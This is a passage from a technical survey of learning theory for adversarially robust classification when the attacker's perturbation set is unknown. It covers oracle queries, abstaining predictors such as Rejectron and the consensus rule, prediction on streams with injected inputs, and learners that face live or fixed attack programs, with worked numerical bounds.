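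In the admissions setting, Lechner and colleagues use observations instead of an oracle. The university publishes a rule, looks at the altered applications it receives, without knowing which applicants will succeed, and revises the rule. When no rule is perfectly robust, a binary search over a discretized version of the class of rules takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds if a joint VC dimension of the rules and the sets of adjustments is finite.

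### Several ordered families

A defender may not know which norm describes the attack, let alone the radius. Lechner and colleagues consider ℓp balls of every radius for p = 0, 1, 2 and ∞. For an image, these limit the number of changed pixels, the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes, their Euclidean length and the largest single change, respectively. For a fixed p, the balls form a totally ordered family, but for two balls with different p, often neither contains the other. A Euclidean ball of radius 1 allows one pixel to change by 1, whereas an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 forbids this but allows every pixel to change by 0.5 at once. The collection is therefore a union of four totally ordered families. Any k perturbation sets also form a union of k such families, since each set is a totally ordered family by itself.

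In this model the attacker has one true perturbation set, and the learner doesn't know which one. With several attacks at once, the attacker could instead choose among the sets for each input.

Clean examples are not enough even for two ordered families, as the two-world construction with radii 4 and 2 shows. With a perfect attack oracle, the learner can proceed in two stages in the realizable setting. It first runs the algorithm for ordered families once for each of the k families, each time assuming that the family contains the true perturbation set U*. If no candidate in a family is consistent with the sample, the learner can drop that family, because it cannot contain U*. With high probability, at least one of the resulting predictors has robust risk at most ε, but the learner doesn't know which one. It then runs Weighted Majority on these predictors, whose Littlestone dimension is at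 most log2 k, and obtains robust risk at most 3ε.

Up to constants, the second stage needs

n = (log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples and n² queries. With k = 4, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, this is about 94,000 examples and nearly 9 billion queries.

When k is small, a less demanding method is to query the oracle about each of the k predictors on fresh examples and keep the one with the fewest failures. Suppose one of four predictors has a robust risk of at most 1%. By standard Chernoff bounds, 1,100 fresh examples are enough to select, with 95% confidence, a predictor with a robust risk of at most 4%. This takes 4,400 queries.

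Direct testing also helps in the agnostic setting. There, Lechner and colleagues run the binary-search method once for each of the k families, which takes k·m² queries. They then choose among the k results with a 2021 agnostic learner that needs exponentially many queries. Testing each result on about log(k/δ)/ε² fresh examples replaces that last step.

Ashkezari studies finite candidate families in the mistake game with altered inputs. The learner runs one copy of the online learner for each candidate, predicts with the majority, and removes every copy that was wrong. When no copies are left, it brings them all back and starts a new phase. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining copies, so a phase with N candidates contains at most about log2 N mistakes. The copy that assumes the true U* is wrong at most L times, where L is the best achievable number of mistakes for known U*.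 There can therefore be at most L + 1 phases, and the learner makes at most

(L + 1) · log2 N

mistakes. With 16 candidates and L = 3, this is 16. The bound holds even if some of the false candidates would allow unlimited mistakes. Ashkezari leaves infinite families with some structure, such as balls of unknown radius, as an open problem.

### Two unknown radii

A family can become impossible to learn when it has two unknown radii instead of one. This happens in the earlier example from Lechner and colleagues with thresholds and the points −3 and 3. There, the attacker can move inputs at or below 0 by less than a and inputs above 0 by less than b.

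When a + b = 6, only the threshold a − 3 is robust, and every other threshold has a robust risk of at least 0.5. No two candidates with a + b = 6 are comparable, because raising a lowers b, so a totally ordered family contains at most one of them. No finite union of ordered families contains them all, so the method for unions doesn't apply.

The same kind of counting as for threshold chains shows that no other method works either. Suppose a is one of N equally spaced values between 0 and 6. The oracle may again answer each query in a way that reveals only whether a lies above or below one of these values. After T queries, a deterministic learner can end with at most 2^T different predictors, each with a robust risk below 0.5 for at most one value of a. With 20 queries and a billion values, the learner succeeds for at most about 0.1% of them. The same limit holds for the average success rate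 of a randomized learner when a is drawn at random. Since N can be as large as we like, no finite number of queries is enough.

The difficulty disappears if the learner knows that the two reachable regions are at least a certain distance apart. If a + b is at most 5.9, the gap between them is at least 0.1 wide, so one of the 61 thresholds −3, −2.9, …, 3 must be robust. These thresholds have Littlestone dimension 5, and CycleRobust finds a robust predictor after at most five corrections. Work on known perturbation sets uses a similar assumption, called tolerance, in which the learner competes only with the best hypothesis for a slightly larger set. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) uses this assumption.

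The family with a + b ≤ 5.9 can be learned from this data even though it isn't a finite union of ordered families, so being such a union is sufficient but not necessary. Lechner and colleagues leave open which property of H and the candidate family together determines whether learning is possible. When U is completely unknown and the learner has a perfect attack oracle, the Littlestone dimension of H determines this, but no comparable quantity is known for partial knowledge.

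## What changes if the predictor may abstain?

All the impossibility results so far rely on the predictor having to label every input. If it may abstain, it can do so where worlds A and B require different labels. Lechner and colleagues show that, with abstention, clean examples alone are enough for some problems that a learner without it cannot solve even with a perfect attack oracle.

They measure success with the adversarial abstention loss. An example (x, y) counts as an error in either of two cases:

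- The predictor fails to output y on x itself, because it gives the wrong label or because it abstains.
- The predictor gives the wrong label to some altered input z in U(x).

Abstaining on an altered input therefore incurs no loss, while abstaining on a clean one incurs the same loss as a mistake. A predictor that always abstains has the worst possible loss, 1. For a predictor that never abstains, the expected loss equals the robust risk. The guarantees below are for the realizable setting, where the learner must bring the expected loss down to ε.

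### Answering where several predictors agree

Take the thresholds with two unknown radii again, where the attacker can move −3 (label 1) by less than a and 3 (label 0) by less than b. When a + b = 6, no finite number of oracle queries is enough, but a learner that may abstain needs none:

1. Assume that only inputs on the left can move, and fit the largest possible a. This is 6, which lets −3 reach everything up to 3. The fitted predictor outputs 1 on all numbers below 3 and 0 on the rest.
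2. Assume that only inputs on the right can move, and fit the largest possible b. This is also 6, and the fitted predictor outputs 1 up to −3 and 0 on everything above it.
3. Output the label on which the two predictors agree, and abstain where they disagree.

The combined predictor labels both clean points correctly and abstains between them. On any input the attacker can reach from −3, the first predictor outputs 1, so the combination either outputs 1 or abstains. The second predictor protects inputs reachable from 3 in the same way. The learner never finds out a and b, but it only needs neither to exceed its fitted value. This holds because a threshold that is robust when both sides can move is also robust when only one can.

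The same idea works when the candidate family is a union of k totally ordered families. The learner fits one predictor per family, using the method for ordered families, and answers only where all k agree. If a family contains no candidate that fits the sample, the learner adds the perturbation set that changes nothing, which always fits. Lechner and colleagues prove that

d · 2^d · k² · log(k/δ) / ε

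clean examples are enough, up to a constant factor.

The published proof gets the factor k² by adding up the disagreements between all pairs of predictors, but a simpler count gives k. If the predictors disagree on a clean input, at least one of them is wrong. So the combination can fail on an example only if the predictor from the true family is not robustly correct on it or one of the others mislabels the clean input. With four norms and a target of ε = 0.04, each predictor may fail on up to 1% of examples, whereas the published proof requires at most about 0.12%.

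### Answering only where every consistent hypothesis agrees

The strongest result of Lechner and colleagues does not require a candidate family of perturbation sets. The learner keeps every hypothesis in H that labels the clean sample correctly, answers where all of them agree, and abstains everywhere else. If H has a finite disagreement coefficient, this consensus rule succeeds against every perturbation set.

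The disagreement coefficient measures how quickly disagreement shrinks as hypotheses get closer to the truth. Let h* be a hypothesis with zero robust risk, and let B(r) contain every hypothesis that differs from h* on a random clean input with probability at most r. The disagreement region DIS(B(r)) consists of the inputs to which at least two members of B(r) give different labels. The coefficient θ is the largest value of

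P(DIS(B(r))) / r

over all r between 0 and 1 and all data distributions, where P is the probability of drawing a clean input from the region.

For thresholds, θ is 2. If clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 0.5, the hypotheses that differ from it with probability at most 0.01 have thresholds from 0.49 to 0.51. They disagree only between those two values, a region of probability 0.02. Under any distribution, the hypotheses that differ from the true threshold with probability at most r disagree only in a region that has probability at most r on each side of it.

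With enough clean examples, every hypothesis that fits the sample has an ordinary error rate of at most ε/θ and so belongs to B(ε/θ). By the definition of θ, these hypotheses disagree on clean inputs with probability at most ε, which limits how often the learner abstains on such inputs. The robust hypothesis h* also fits the sample, so whenever the learner answers, it gives the same label as h*, which is correct on every altered input, whatever U is. Lechner and colleagues state a sample complexity of order θ²·(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

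For thresholds, a direct count gives a tighter bound. Among m + 1 examples, only the largest input with label 1 and the smallest with label 0 can fall in the disagreement region of the others. A new example is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the expected loss is at most 2/(m + 1), or 1% when m = 199.

Many simple classes have an infinite coefficient. An interval hypothesis outputs 1 between two end points and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the true interval is a single point, which the sample misses. However small r is, every other input lies in some interval short enough to differ from the truth with probability below r. The disagreement region then contains every input, so the ratio is 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks. The consensus rule would abstain on practically every new input, because a tiny interval might lie between any two examples. Linear predictors in the plane have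 the same problem when the inputs lie on a circle, since a line can cut off an arbitrarily small arc around any of them.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses the star number to describe when the consensus rule works. The star number is the largest s for which there are s inputs and a hypothesis h0 such that, for each input, another hypothesis disagrees with h0 on that input and agrees with it on the other s − 1. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) relates the star number to the worst-case disagreement coefficient.

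A finite coefficient is sufficient but not necessary. Lechner and colleagues also consider learners that output a set of predictors called a cover. For every candidate perturbation set, the cover contains a predictor whose robust risk is within ε/2 of the best in H. If the predictors in the cover disagree on clean inputs with probability at most ε/2, then a predictor that answers only where they all agree has a loss of at most ε. The k fitted predictors and the set of all consistent hypotheses are both covers.

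This more general theorem also applies to intervals. If the sample has no examples labeled 1, such examples must be rare, and the predictor "always 0" is a cover by itself. If the sample has some, the learner can use all consistent intervals, which disagree only in the gaps on either side of the observed 1s. At most four of m + 1 examples can cause an error when left out, so the expected loss is at most 4/(m + 1) for every perturbation set.

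### Test inputs from anywhere

The consensus rule does not use U, so one can also drop the assumption that the attacker starts from a clean input. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the attacker may submit any inputs, and some hypothesis f in H labels every input correctly, altered or not. If f is robust under U, an altered input has the same label as the original.

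Clean examples are no longer enough for intervals. If all the training labels are 0, the true interval may lie in any gap between training inputs. When a learner answers 0 in the gaps, the attacker can find one input with label 1 and submit it again and again. A learner that abstains in every gap rejects almost all clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training examples and n test inputs:

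1. Choose a hypothesis h that fits the training examples.
2. Look for another hypothesis c that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If such a c exists, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat the search.
4. If none exists, use h to label the inputs that remain.

Suppose ε = 0.05, the batch has 1,000 inputs, all the training labels are 0, and the attacker submits the same misclassified input 80 times. An interval around this input contains at least 8% of the batch but no training inputs, so Rejectron rejects the input. If the test inputs are instead spread out like the training inputs, every interval that contains more than 50 of them also contains a training input, and Rejectron accepts them all.

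When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h misclassifies make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. Otherwise the true f, which agrees with h on the training inputs, would have qualified as c. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, and a small number of hypotheses define the rejected region, so a fresh clean input is rejected with probability of order d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors.

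Choosing ε to balance the two rates makes both about √(d/n), again up to logarithmic factors. For intervals and n = 100,000, the bounds are about 2.7% for wrong answers in the batch and 2.7% for rejections of clean inputs. They hold even if the attacker knows h, the training data and the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes, so learning them requires on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs, compared with d/ε for ordinary learning. Rejectron also has to wait for a batch, and its guarantee allows a few attacks in each batch to succeed.

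Finding c in the second step can be hard to compute. Rejectron gives the test inputs the opposite of h's labels, adds many copies of the training examples, and looks for the hypothesis with the fewest errors on this mixture. There may be no hypothesis that fits the mixture perfectly, so the search must tolerate noisy labels. Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a weaker tool is enough, "reliable" learning, which tolerates noise in one direction. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that h labels 1 from those it labels 0. Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it rejects whatever they flag.

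They also proved the converse, that any efficient learner for this model yields an efficient reliable learner. This equivalence makes parity functions efficiently learnable with arbitrary test inputs, although nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning them with noise. An efficient learner for conjunctions would also solve the long-standing problem of learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions.

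Rejecting whole batches instead of single inputs does not make the problem easier. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any efficient learner that accepts or rejects entire batches into one that rejects individual inputs, so halfspaces are as hard to learn with batch rejection as with individual rejection. They become efficiently learnable under every distribution if the learner can use membership queries to ask for labels before it sees the test inputs. Assumptions about the clean data also help. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns DNF formulas in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial, when the training inputs are uniformly random bit strings.

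### Streams with injected inputs

Goel and colleagues study a learner that must respond to each of T inputs as it arrives. Most of the inputs may come from an attacker, and the rest are drawn independently from a clean distribution. The learner never finds out which are which. For each input, it predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the true label, which always agrees with some hypothesis in H. Wrong predictions count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only in clean rounds.

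On thresholds, the consensus rule makes no mistakes, and its expected number of clean abstentions is at most about 2·ln T, or 28 in a million rounds. For classes with an infinite star number, the learner does better by risking some mistakes. Suppose, for example, that the inputs with label 1 form at most k intervals. The learner can answer whenever the nearest earlier examples on both sides have the same label. Each mistake then reveals a new interval, so there are at most k mistakes, and the number of clean abstentions is of order k·log T.

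For general classes, Goel and colleagues assume that the learner knows the clean distribution. They obtained at most d²·log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions in expectation. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the mistakes to order d·log T. Their learner keeps a set V of hypotheses consistent with its past mistakes. Let ρ_k be the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, with ρ_0 = 1. For a parameter β, the uncertainty that remains is

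Θ(V) = ρ_0 + β·ρ_1 + … + β^d·ρ_d.

When an input x arrives, the learner computes Θ for the members of V that output 0 on x and for those that output 1. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. After a mistake, V shrinks to the group with the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

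d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. The two values can add up to more than Θ(V) only because of sets of inputs that V can label in every way together with x. When x is itself a random clean input, k inputs plus x are k + 1 clean inputs, which have β times the weight in Θ(V). The average excess is therefore at most Θ(V)/β. The learner abstains only if the excess is more than Θ(V)/2, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2/β. With β = T = 1,000,000 and d = 1, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two clean inputs.

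Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that if the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, some class of VC dimension 1 forces at least on the order of √T errors over T rounds, counting both mistakes and abstentions on clean examples. Their hypotheses are paths down a tree in which every node has many children. For a million rounds, the attacker divides the stream into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block shows random children of one node on the true path, and only one of those children has the label 1. Until it appears, an answer on a new child has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Only one block, chosen at random, is clean, so each abstention also adds 1/1,000 of an error on average. Any learner therefore makes several hundred errors in expectation.

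If the learner estimates the probabilities ρ_k from past inputs, an attacker can distort the estimates by submitting many copies of the same input. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension. It combines many weak learners, at least one of which relies only on clean data, and makes on the order of T^(3/4) errors, ignoring d and logarithmic factors. Blanchard and colleagues instead use a weighted count of the sets of past examples whose labels could still vary freely given all the others. Extra copies do not reduce this count. They achieve order T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off in general. Choosing α to minimize the sum of mistakes and abstentions gives a total of order √(dT).

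These results for unknown distributions assume that the attacker fixes the injected inputs and their positions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues give similar bounds against attackers who react to the learner, for linear predictors and other classes with extra structure. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such attackers. The basic model also assumes that the learner always sees the correct label, but Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same bounds when the learner sees no label after abstaining.

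### Can an attacker force constant abstention?

An attacker who cannot cause wrong answers may still be able to stop the predictor from answering. In world A, the attacker can move −3 to 0 every time it occurs. The threshold predictor that abstains between −3 and 3 then fails to answer half of all requests, although its abstention loss is zero. A learner with only clean data cannot fix this, because the correct label of 0 differs between worlds A and B. The guarantees do limit abstention, but only on some inputs:

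| Method | Where abstention is limited | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rule, finite coefficient | Clean inputs | Probability ε |
| Rejectron | Unaltered test inputs | Fraction of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors |
| Rejecting whole batches | Batches from exactly the training distribution | Small probability δ |
| Stream, known distribution | Clean rounds | 2 in expectation |
| Stream, unknown distribution, attacks fixed in advance | Clean rounds | Order √(dT) in expectation |

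None of these methods guarantees an answer on an altered input, but most prevent an attacker from denying service to everyone else. With Rejectron, an attacker who alters 10% of a batch can get at most that 10% rejected, plus a small fraction of false rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues also limit rejections of inputs that the attacker makes more common without altering them. If such inputs are at most ten times as frequent as in training, and the rejection rate on clean inputs is 0.5%, they add at most 5 percentage points to the rejection rate.

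Batch rejection offers much less protection, since a few injected inputs may make the learner reject everyone's inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore study "tolerant" learners, which must accept a batch whenever its distribution is close enough to the training distribution.

The harm from abstaining depends on what happens next. Yu and Blanchard suggest a cautious default policy for content moderation and human review for medical diagnoses. An attacker could still overload the reviewers, and none of these losses accounts for that. Even without an attack, a predictor can abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method when the training data underrepresent some of the people it will classify, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

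## What if the attacker is imperfect or keeps changing?

Unlike a perfect attack oracle, real attack programs cannot certify that no perturbation in U(x) fools the predictor. Projected gradient descent, the standard program for attacking neural networks, repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the network's error, but it can miss perturbations that would have worked. Real attackers also change their methods. Montasser and colleagues study two models for these conditions. In the live model, the learner faces an actual attacker and updates its predictor after each successful attack. In the train-then-ship model, the learner trains against a fixed attack program and then releases a predictor that never changes.

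### Learning from a live attacker

Each round of the live model starts with an example (x, y) drawn from D. The attacker sees the example and the learner's current predictor, then submits some z in U(x). The learner sees only z, predicts a label, finds out the true one, and may then update its predictor. The attack succeeds if the prediction was wrong, and the learner tries to limit the number of successful attacks over an unlimited number of rounds. The model assumes that some hypothesis h* in H has zero robust risk.

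An ordinary online learner can do this. Each successful attack is a mistake on the input z with label y, and every revealed label agrees with h*, as with CycleRobust. The attacker therefore has no more power than the adversary in the mistake game, so at most lit attacks can succeed against the best online learner.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses z. The attacker may be weak, learn from its failures, or be replaced by one with better tools. U could even change between rounds, as long as h* stays correct on every submitted input. If H consists of 1,025 thresholds, at most ten attacks succeed, no matter how many rounds the system runs.

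However, the bound doesn't limit when the attacks succeed. An attacker can submit unaltered inputs for a year and then use a perturbation that would have worked on the first day, so a year without successful attacks does not show that the predictor is robust. The bound also assumes immediate updates. If a system handles 1,000 inputs a day and updates overnight, an attacker can repeat the same successful attack until the update. With lit = 10, this can happen on ten days, for a total of 10,000 successful attacks.

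The learner must also find out the true label. If there are only two labels, it just needs to know that its answer was wrong, but if there are more, a user's complaint may not reveal the right one. Montasser and colleagues think the model suits systems whose operators can detect attacks in hindsight and update the predictor, for instance because it runs in the cloud.

In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) study a similar cycle, in which a learner deploys a hypothesis from a finite class and receives a counterexample. They assume that the source of counterexamples treats the learner's hypothesis and the truth interchangeably, as it does when it picks a disagreement at random. If the correct label comes with the counterexample, the expected number of rounds is at most of order lit, and for every class some source of this kind forces that many,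 so less hostile feedback does not generally remove the dependence on lit. If the learner finds out only that its answer was wrong, the bound with k possible labels rises to order lit·k·log k, which is the best possible for some classes.

### How many successes are unavoidable?

Montasser and colleagues reuse the chain of thresholds from their lower bound on oracle queries to prove a lower bound on successful attacks. There is a data distribution for which every learner has some perturbation set and attacker that produce at least log2(Tdim − 1)/2 successful attacks, the same number as in the query bound.

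For 1,025 thresholds, the minimum is 5, half of the upper bound of 10. A rough count also gives 5. If the attacker strikes whenever it can, it succeeds in about half of the rounds, because it can beat any wrong threshold from exactly one of the two original points. The learner gets at most one yes-or-no answer about the perturbation set per round, whether or not an attack succeeds. Finding one set among 1,024 takes ten answers, and about five of them come from successful attacks.

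As with queries, the bound for general classes is only of order log log lit, and for thresholds, more clean data cannot remove the dependence on lit. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether more data would help with other classes. If lit is infinite, there is no fixed limit on how many times the attacker can succeed.

A safety margin can get around this last result. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) compares an online learner with the best hypothesis that stays correct when each input moves by up to a known distance γ. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most √(T·d·log(eC/d)) more mistakes than that hypothesis, a bound that does not involve the Littlestone dimension. Here C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the input space.

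The inputs in that paper are not attacked, but the idea also works in the live model. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and some threshold correctly labels every reachable input and every point within 0.001 of one. The learner can round each input to the nearest of the 500 points 0.001, 0.003, …, 0.999. Thresholds can label these points in only 501 ways. If the learner predicts by majority vote among the labellings that agree with all corrections so far, each successful attack eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings, so at most eight attacks can succeed, even though lit is infinite and the learner doesn't know U.

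### Training against an imperfect attacker

Many developers want to test a predictor before they release it. In the train-then-ship model, the learner has an attack program A, which takes a predictor h and an example (x, y) and returns an input. The learner tries to minimize

err_A(h) = probability that h mislabels the input A returns,

where the probability covers both the random example and any random choices inside A. If A is perfect, this equals the robust risk. If A misses some perturbations, it can be much lower.

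The method is the "longest survivor" rule, a technique from the 1980s:

1. Start with the online learner's initial predictor.
2. Take the next training example and let A attack the current predictor there.
3. If the attack succeeds, give the online learner the returned input with its correct label, and continue with the updated predictor.
4. Stop when one predictor has survived enough attacks in a row, and output it.

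Suppose lit = 10, and the learner wants err_A to be at most ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The online learner makes at most ten mistakes, so the procedure tries at most 11 predictors. A predictor with err_A above 0.1 survives k attacks in a row with probability at most 0.9^k, which is below e^(−0.1k). To allow for all 11 predictors, the learner needs

11 · e^(−0.1k) ≤ 0.05,

so k must be at least ln(220)/0.1, or about 54. In the worst case, each of the first ten predictors survives 53 attacks and falls to the next one, and the eleventh survives 54. The total is 11 × 54 = 594 attacks, each on a new training example. If the first ten predictors all fall immediately, 64 attacks are enough.

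The calculation works because each predictor depends only on earlier examples, so the next 54 examples act as a fresh test. In general, the rule needs on the order of lit·log(lit/δ)/ε examples and the same number of attacks.

The rule also works with a perfect oracle, where it guarantees a low robust risk. CycleRobust needs only 300 examples for the same accuracy and confidence, by the earlier block calculation. But it may make 3,300 queries because it returns to each example many times.

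The theorem of Montasser and colleagues requires only that some hypothesis in H has zero error against the attacker A, but their proof uses the stronger assumption that some h* has zero robust risk. The difference matters when A is imperfect, because A might fail to find an input that h* misclassifies when attacking h*, but return that same input when attacking another predictor. The correction would then contradict h*, and the mistake bound would no longer apply.

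It is unknown whether the number of examples can depend on the VC dimension instead of lit. With a perfect oracle, learners achieve this by voting, but that method can fail when the attacker is imperfect. If a vote is wrong on some input, at least half of its members are wrong there too, so a perfect attacker would have found those errors during training. An imperfect attacker might find that input only when it attacks the vote, so low err_A for every member does not guarantee low err_A for the vote. Montasser's bagging method needs members that are robust to every perturbation of their training examples, which an imperfect attacker cannot guarantee.

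### Why the guarantee covers only the training attacker

In world A of the two-world example, an attacker can move −3 as far as 2. Suppose the training program never tries moving it beyond −1. The threshold 0 withstands all of the program's attacks, so err_A is 0. But an attacker who submits the input 1 succeeds whenever the original point is −3, so the robust risk is 0.5. Running the same program on more examples would not reveal the problem.

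The strength of an attack program also depends on the predictor it is attacking. A predictor may survive because it is robust or because it confuses that program, and the longest-survivor rule doesn't distinguish these cases. The rule also requires the program to behave the same way throughout. If the program withheld its stronger attacks until after the predictor's release, surviving the test would be no evidence of robustness.

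Montasser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that adversarial learning is partly an arms race. They cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which showed that a different attack may easily defeat a predictor trained to resist a specific one. They reply that their method turns any new attack into a defence. Because the learner uses the attack program as a black box, a defender who obtains a new attack can plug it in and retrain without designing a new algorithm. This could at least shorten the time it takes to respond. In the live model, the learner adapts to new attacks automatically.

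The defender can retrain without losing the old protection by combining the old and new attack programs, just as it would combine perfect oracles. A low error against the combined program means a low error against both. If the online learner keeps its past corrections between releases, old and new corrections count towards the same limit. With lit = 10, at most ten new attacks can ever force the defender to change the predictor.

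This makes the reply strong for classes with a small Littlestone dimension, as long as one hypothesis can withstand all the attacks. It is much weaker for rich classes such as linear predictors over the real numbers, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, so the theorem doesn't rule out an endless cycle of new attacks and retraining. Each new attack also keeps working until the defender obtains it and retrains.

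### When the learner sees the original input

In the live model, the clean examples are drawn at random. In Ashkezari's 2026 mistake game, the adversary chooses the clean examples as well as the perturbations, but it reveals the original x and the label after each prediction. In the basic version of the game, the learner also knows U.

The best achievable number of mistakes is the adversarial Littlestone dimension, L. Ashkezari defines it with a binary tree in which each node holds two originals, x0 and x1, whose perturbation sets overlap. The branch labeled 0 means the original was x0 with label 0, and the branch labeled 1 means it was x1 with label 1. For every path down the tree, some hypothesis in H must correctly label the whole perturbation set of each original chosen along the path. L is the depth of the deepest such tree. If the attacker cannot alter anything, L equals lit.

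The adversary can force L mistakes by showing an input from the overlap at each node and then revealing whichever original contradicts the prediction. To show that the learner can avoid making more than L mistakes, Ashkezari first considers an easier game, in which the learner sees both originals and chooses between them. For each original, the learner finds the remaining hypotheses that would label its whole perturbation set correctly, then chooses the original whose hypotheses have the larger dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

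In the full game, many originals could have produced z. The learner compares every candidate with label 0 to every candidate with label 1, using its strategy for the easier game. If the strategy picks one candidate in all of that candidate's comparisons, the learner predicts its label. Whenever this prediction is wrong, the strategy must have rejected the true original in some comparison, which is a mistake in the easier game. The learner therefore makes at most L mistakes in the full game.

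Knowing U and seeing the originals can help a great deal. Suppose H contains every labelling of 100 inputs, split into ten groups of ten, and the attacker can replace an input with any other from its group. The Littlestone dimension is 100, because the adversary can contradict the learner once on each input. But a robust hypothesis must give every input in a group the same label, so a learner that knows the groups makes at most one mistake in each, and L is 10.

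If the learner knows only that U belongs to a finite family G, the method described earlier runs one copy of the learner for each candidate and takes a majority vote. Ashkezari's bound is (L + 1)·log2|G| mistakes, where L is the dimension for the true set. This is slightly too low. For a family with one member it gives zero, although the adversary can force L mistakes. The proof doesn't count the mistake that removes the last copies at the end of a phase. There can be L such mistakes, which gives

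(L + 1) · log2|G| + L.

With 16 candidates and L = 3, the limit is therefore 19 instead of 16.

In the example with 100 inputs, 1,024 candidate groupings give a limit of 11 × 10 + 10 = 120. This is worse than ignoring the candidates and the originals altogether, since an ordinary online learner makes at most 100 mistakes. Ashkezari's other method for finite families chooses randomly among the copies and gives more weight to those with fewer past mistakes. Its expected number of mistakes is at most

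L* + order (√(L*·log|G|) + log|G|),

where L* is the largest dimension for any candidate. With constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, this is about 25 in the example. But the bound is useless if even one false candidate has infinite dimension, whereas the majority vote still works.

### Learning without the original input

A defender may have the altered file but not the original, and Ashkezari leaves open whether the learner can do without the original. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) shows what a learner can achieve when everyone wants the label 1, as loan applicants want approval. In its setting, the learner publishes a classifier, people alter their data in response, and the learner sees only the altered data and the true label.

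If the classifier wrongly rejects someone, the learner sees that person's original data, because people change nothing when no available change would help them. If it wrongly accepts someone, the original could be any input that the person could have changed into the observed one. Ahmadi and colleagues build both cases into their tree, whose depth gives the optimal number of mistakes for deterministic learners. An attacker who wants any wrong label may alter inputs from either class, so neither kind of mistake would reveal the original.

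Their learner can also handle a finite family of N candidate sets of alterations. When some hypothesis is perfect, the learner makes on the order of Δ·(s + log N) mistakes, up to other logarithmic factors, where s is the largest strategic dimension among the candidates and Δ is the largest number of alterations available to anyone under any candidate. If people depart from the best candidate in M rounds, the bound grows by about Δ·M.

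| Model | Knowledge of U | What the learner sees | Limit when some hypothesis is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live attacker | None | z, then its label | lit successful attacks |
| Train-then-ship | None | x, its label and A's attack z | err_A ≤ ε |
| Ashkezari, known U | Complete | z, then x and its label | L mistakes |
| Ashkezari, finite family | \|G\| candidates | z, then x and its label | (L + 1)·log2\|G\| + L mistakes |
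| Strategic classification | Complete | z, then its label | Strategic Littlestone dimension |

### When no hypothesis is perfect

The agnostic setting is well understood when U is known. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that on the order of d/ε² random examples are necessary and sufficient for fixed confidence. In the 2026 game, Ashkezari compares a randomized learner with the hypothesis that an attacker could have fooled in the fewest rounds. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most on the order of √(T·L·log T) more mistakes than that hypothesis, and no learner can improve on order √(T·L) in general. For T = 10,000 and L = 10, the upper bound is about 960 extra mistakes with constants set to 1. Ashkezari's theorems for finite families cover only the realizable setting.

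Montasser and colleagues leave the agnostic setting open for the live model with an unknown U, but their Weighted Majority analysis gives a partial answer. The algorithm changes its weights only after a successful attack, so the analysis does not depend on a perfect attacker. The number of successful attacks is at most a little over twice the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis could have been fooled, plus a term of order lit·log T.

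No comparable guarantee is known for the train-then-ship model. The longest-survivor rule fails because even the best predictor may not survive for long. If A succeeds against that predictor on 10% of examples, the predictor survives 54 attacks in a row only about 0.3% of the time. The corrections may also contradict each other, in which case the online learner has no mistake bound.

Montasser and colleagues also ask when training against one attacker protects against a different one. If the learner has a program for each of a few possible attackers, combining them is enough. Nobody knows what kind of access to the attackers the learner would need if the family were large, such as all attacks that follow a network's gradients, or if the attack programs adapted during training.

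## Can the perturbation set be learned from data?

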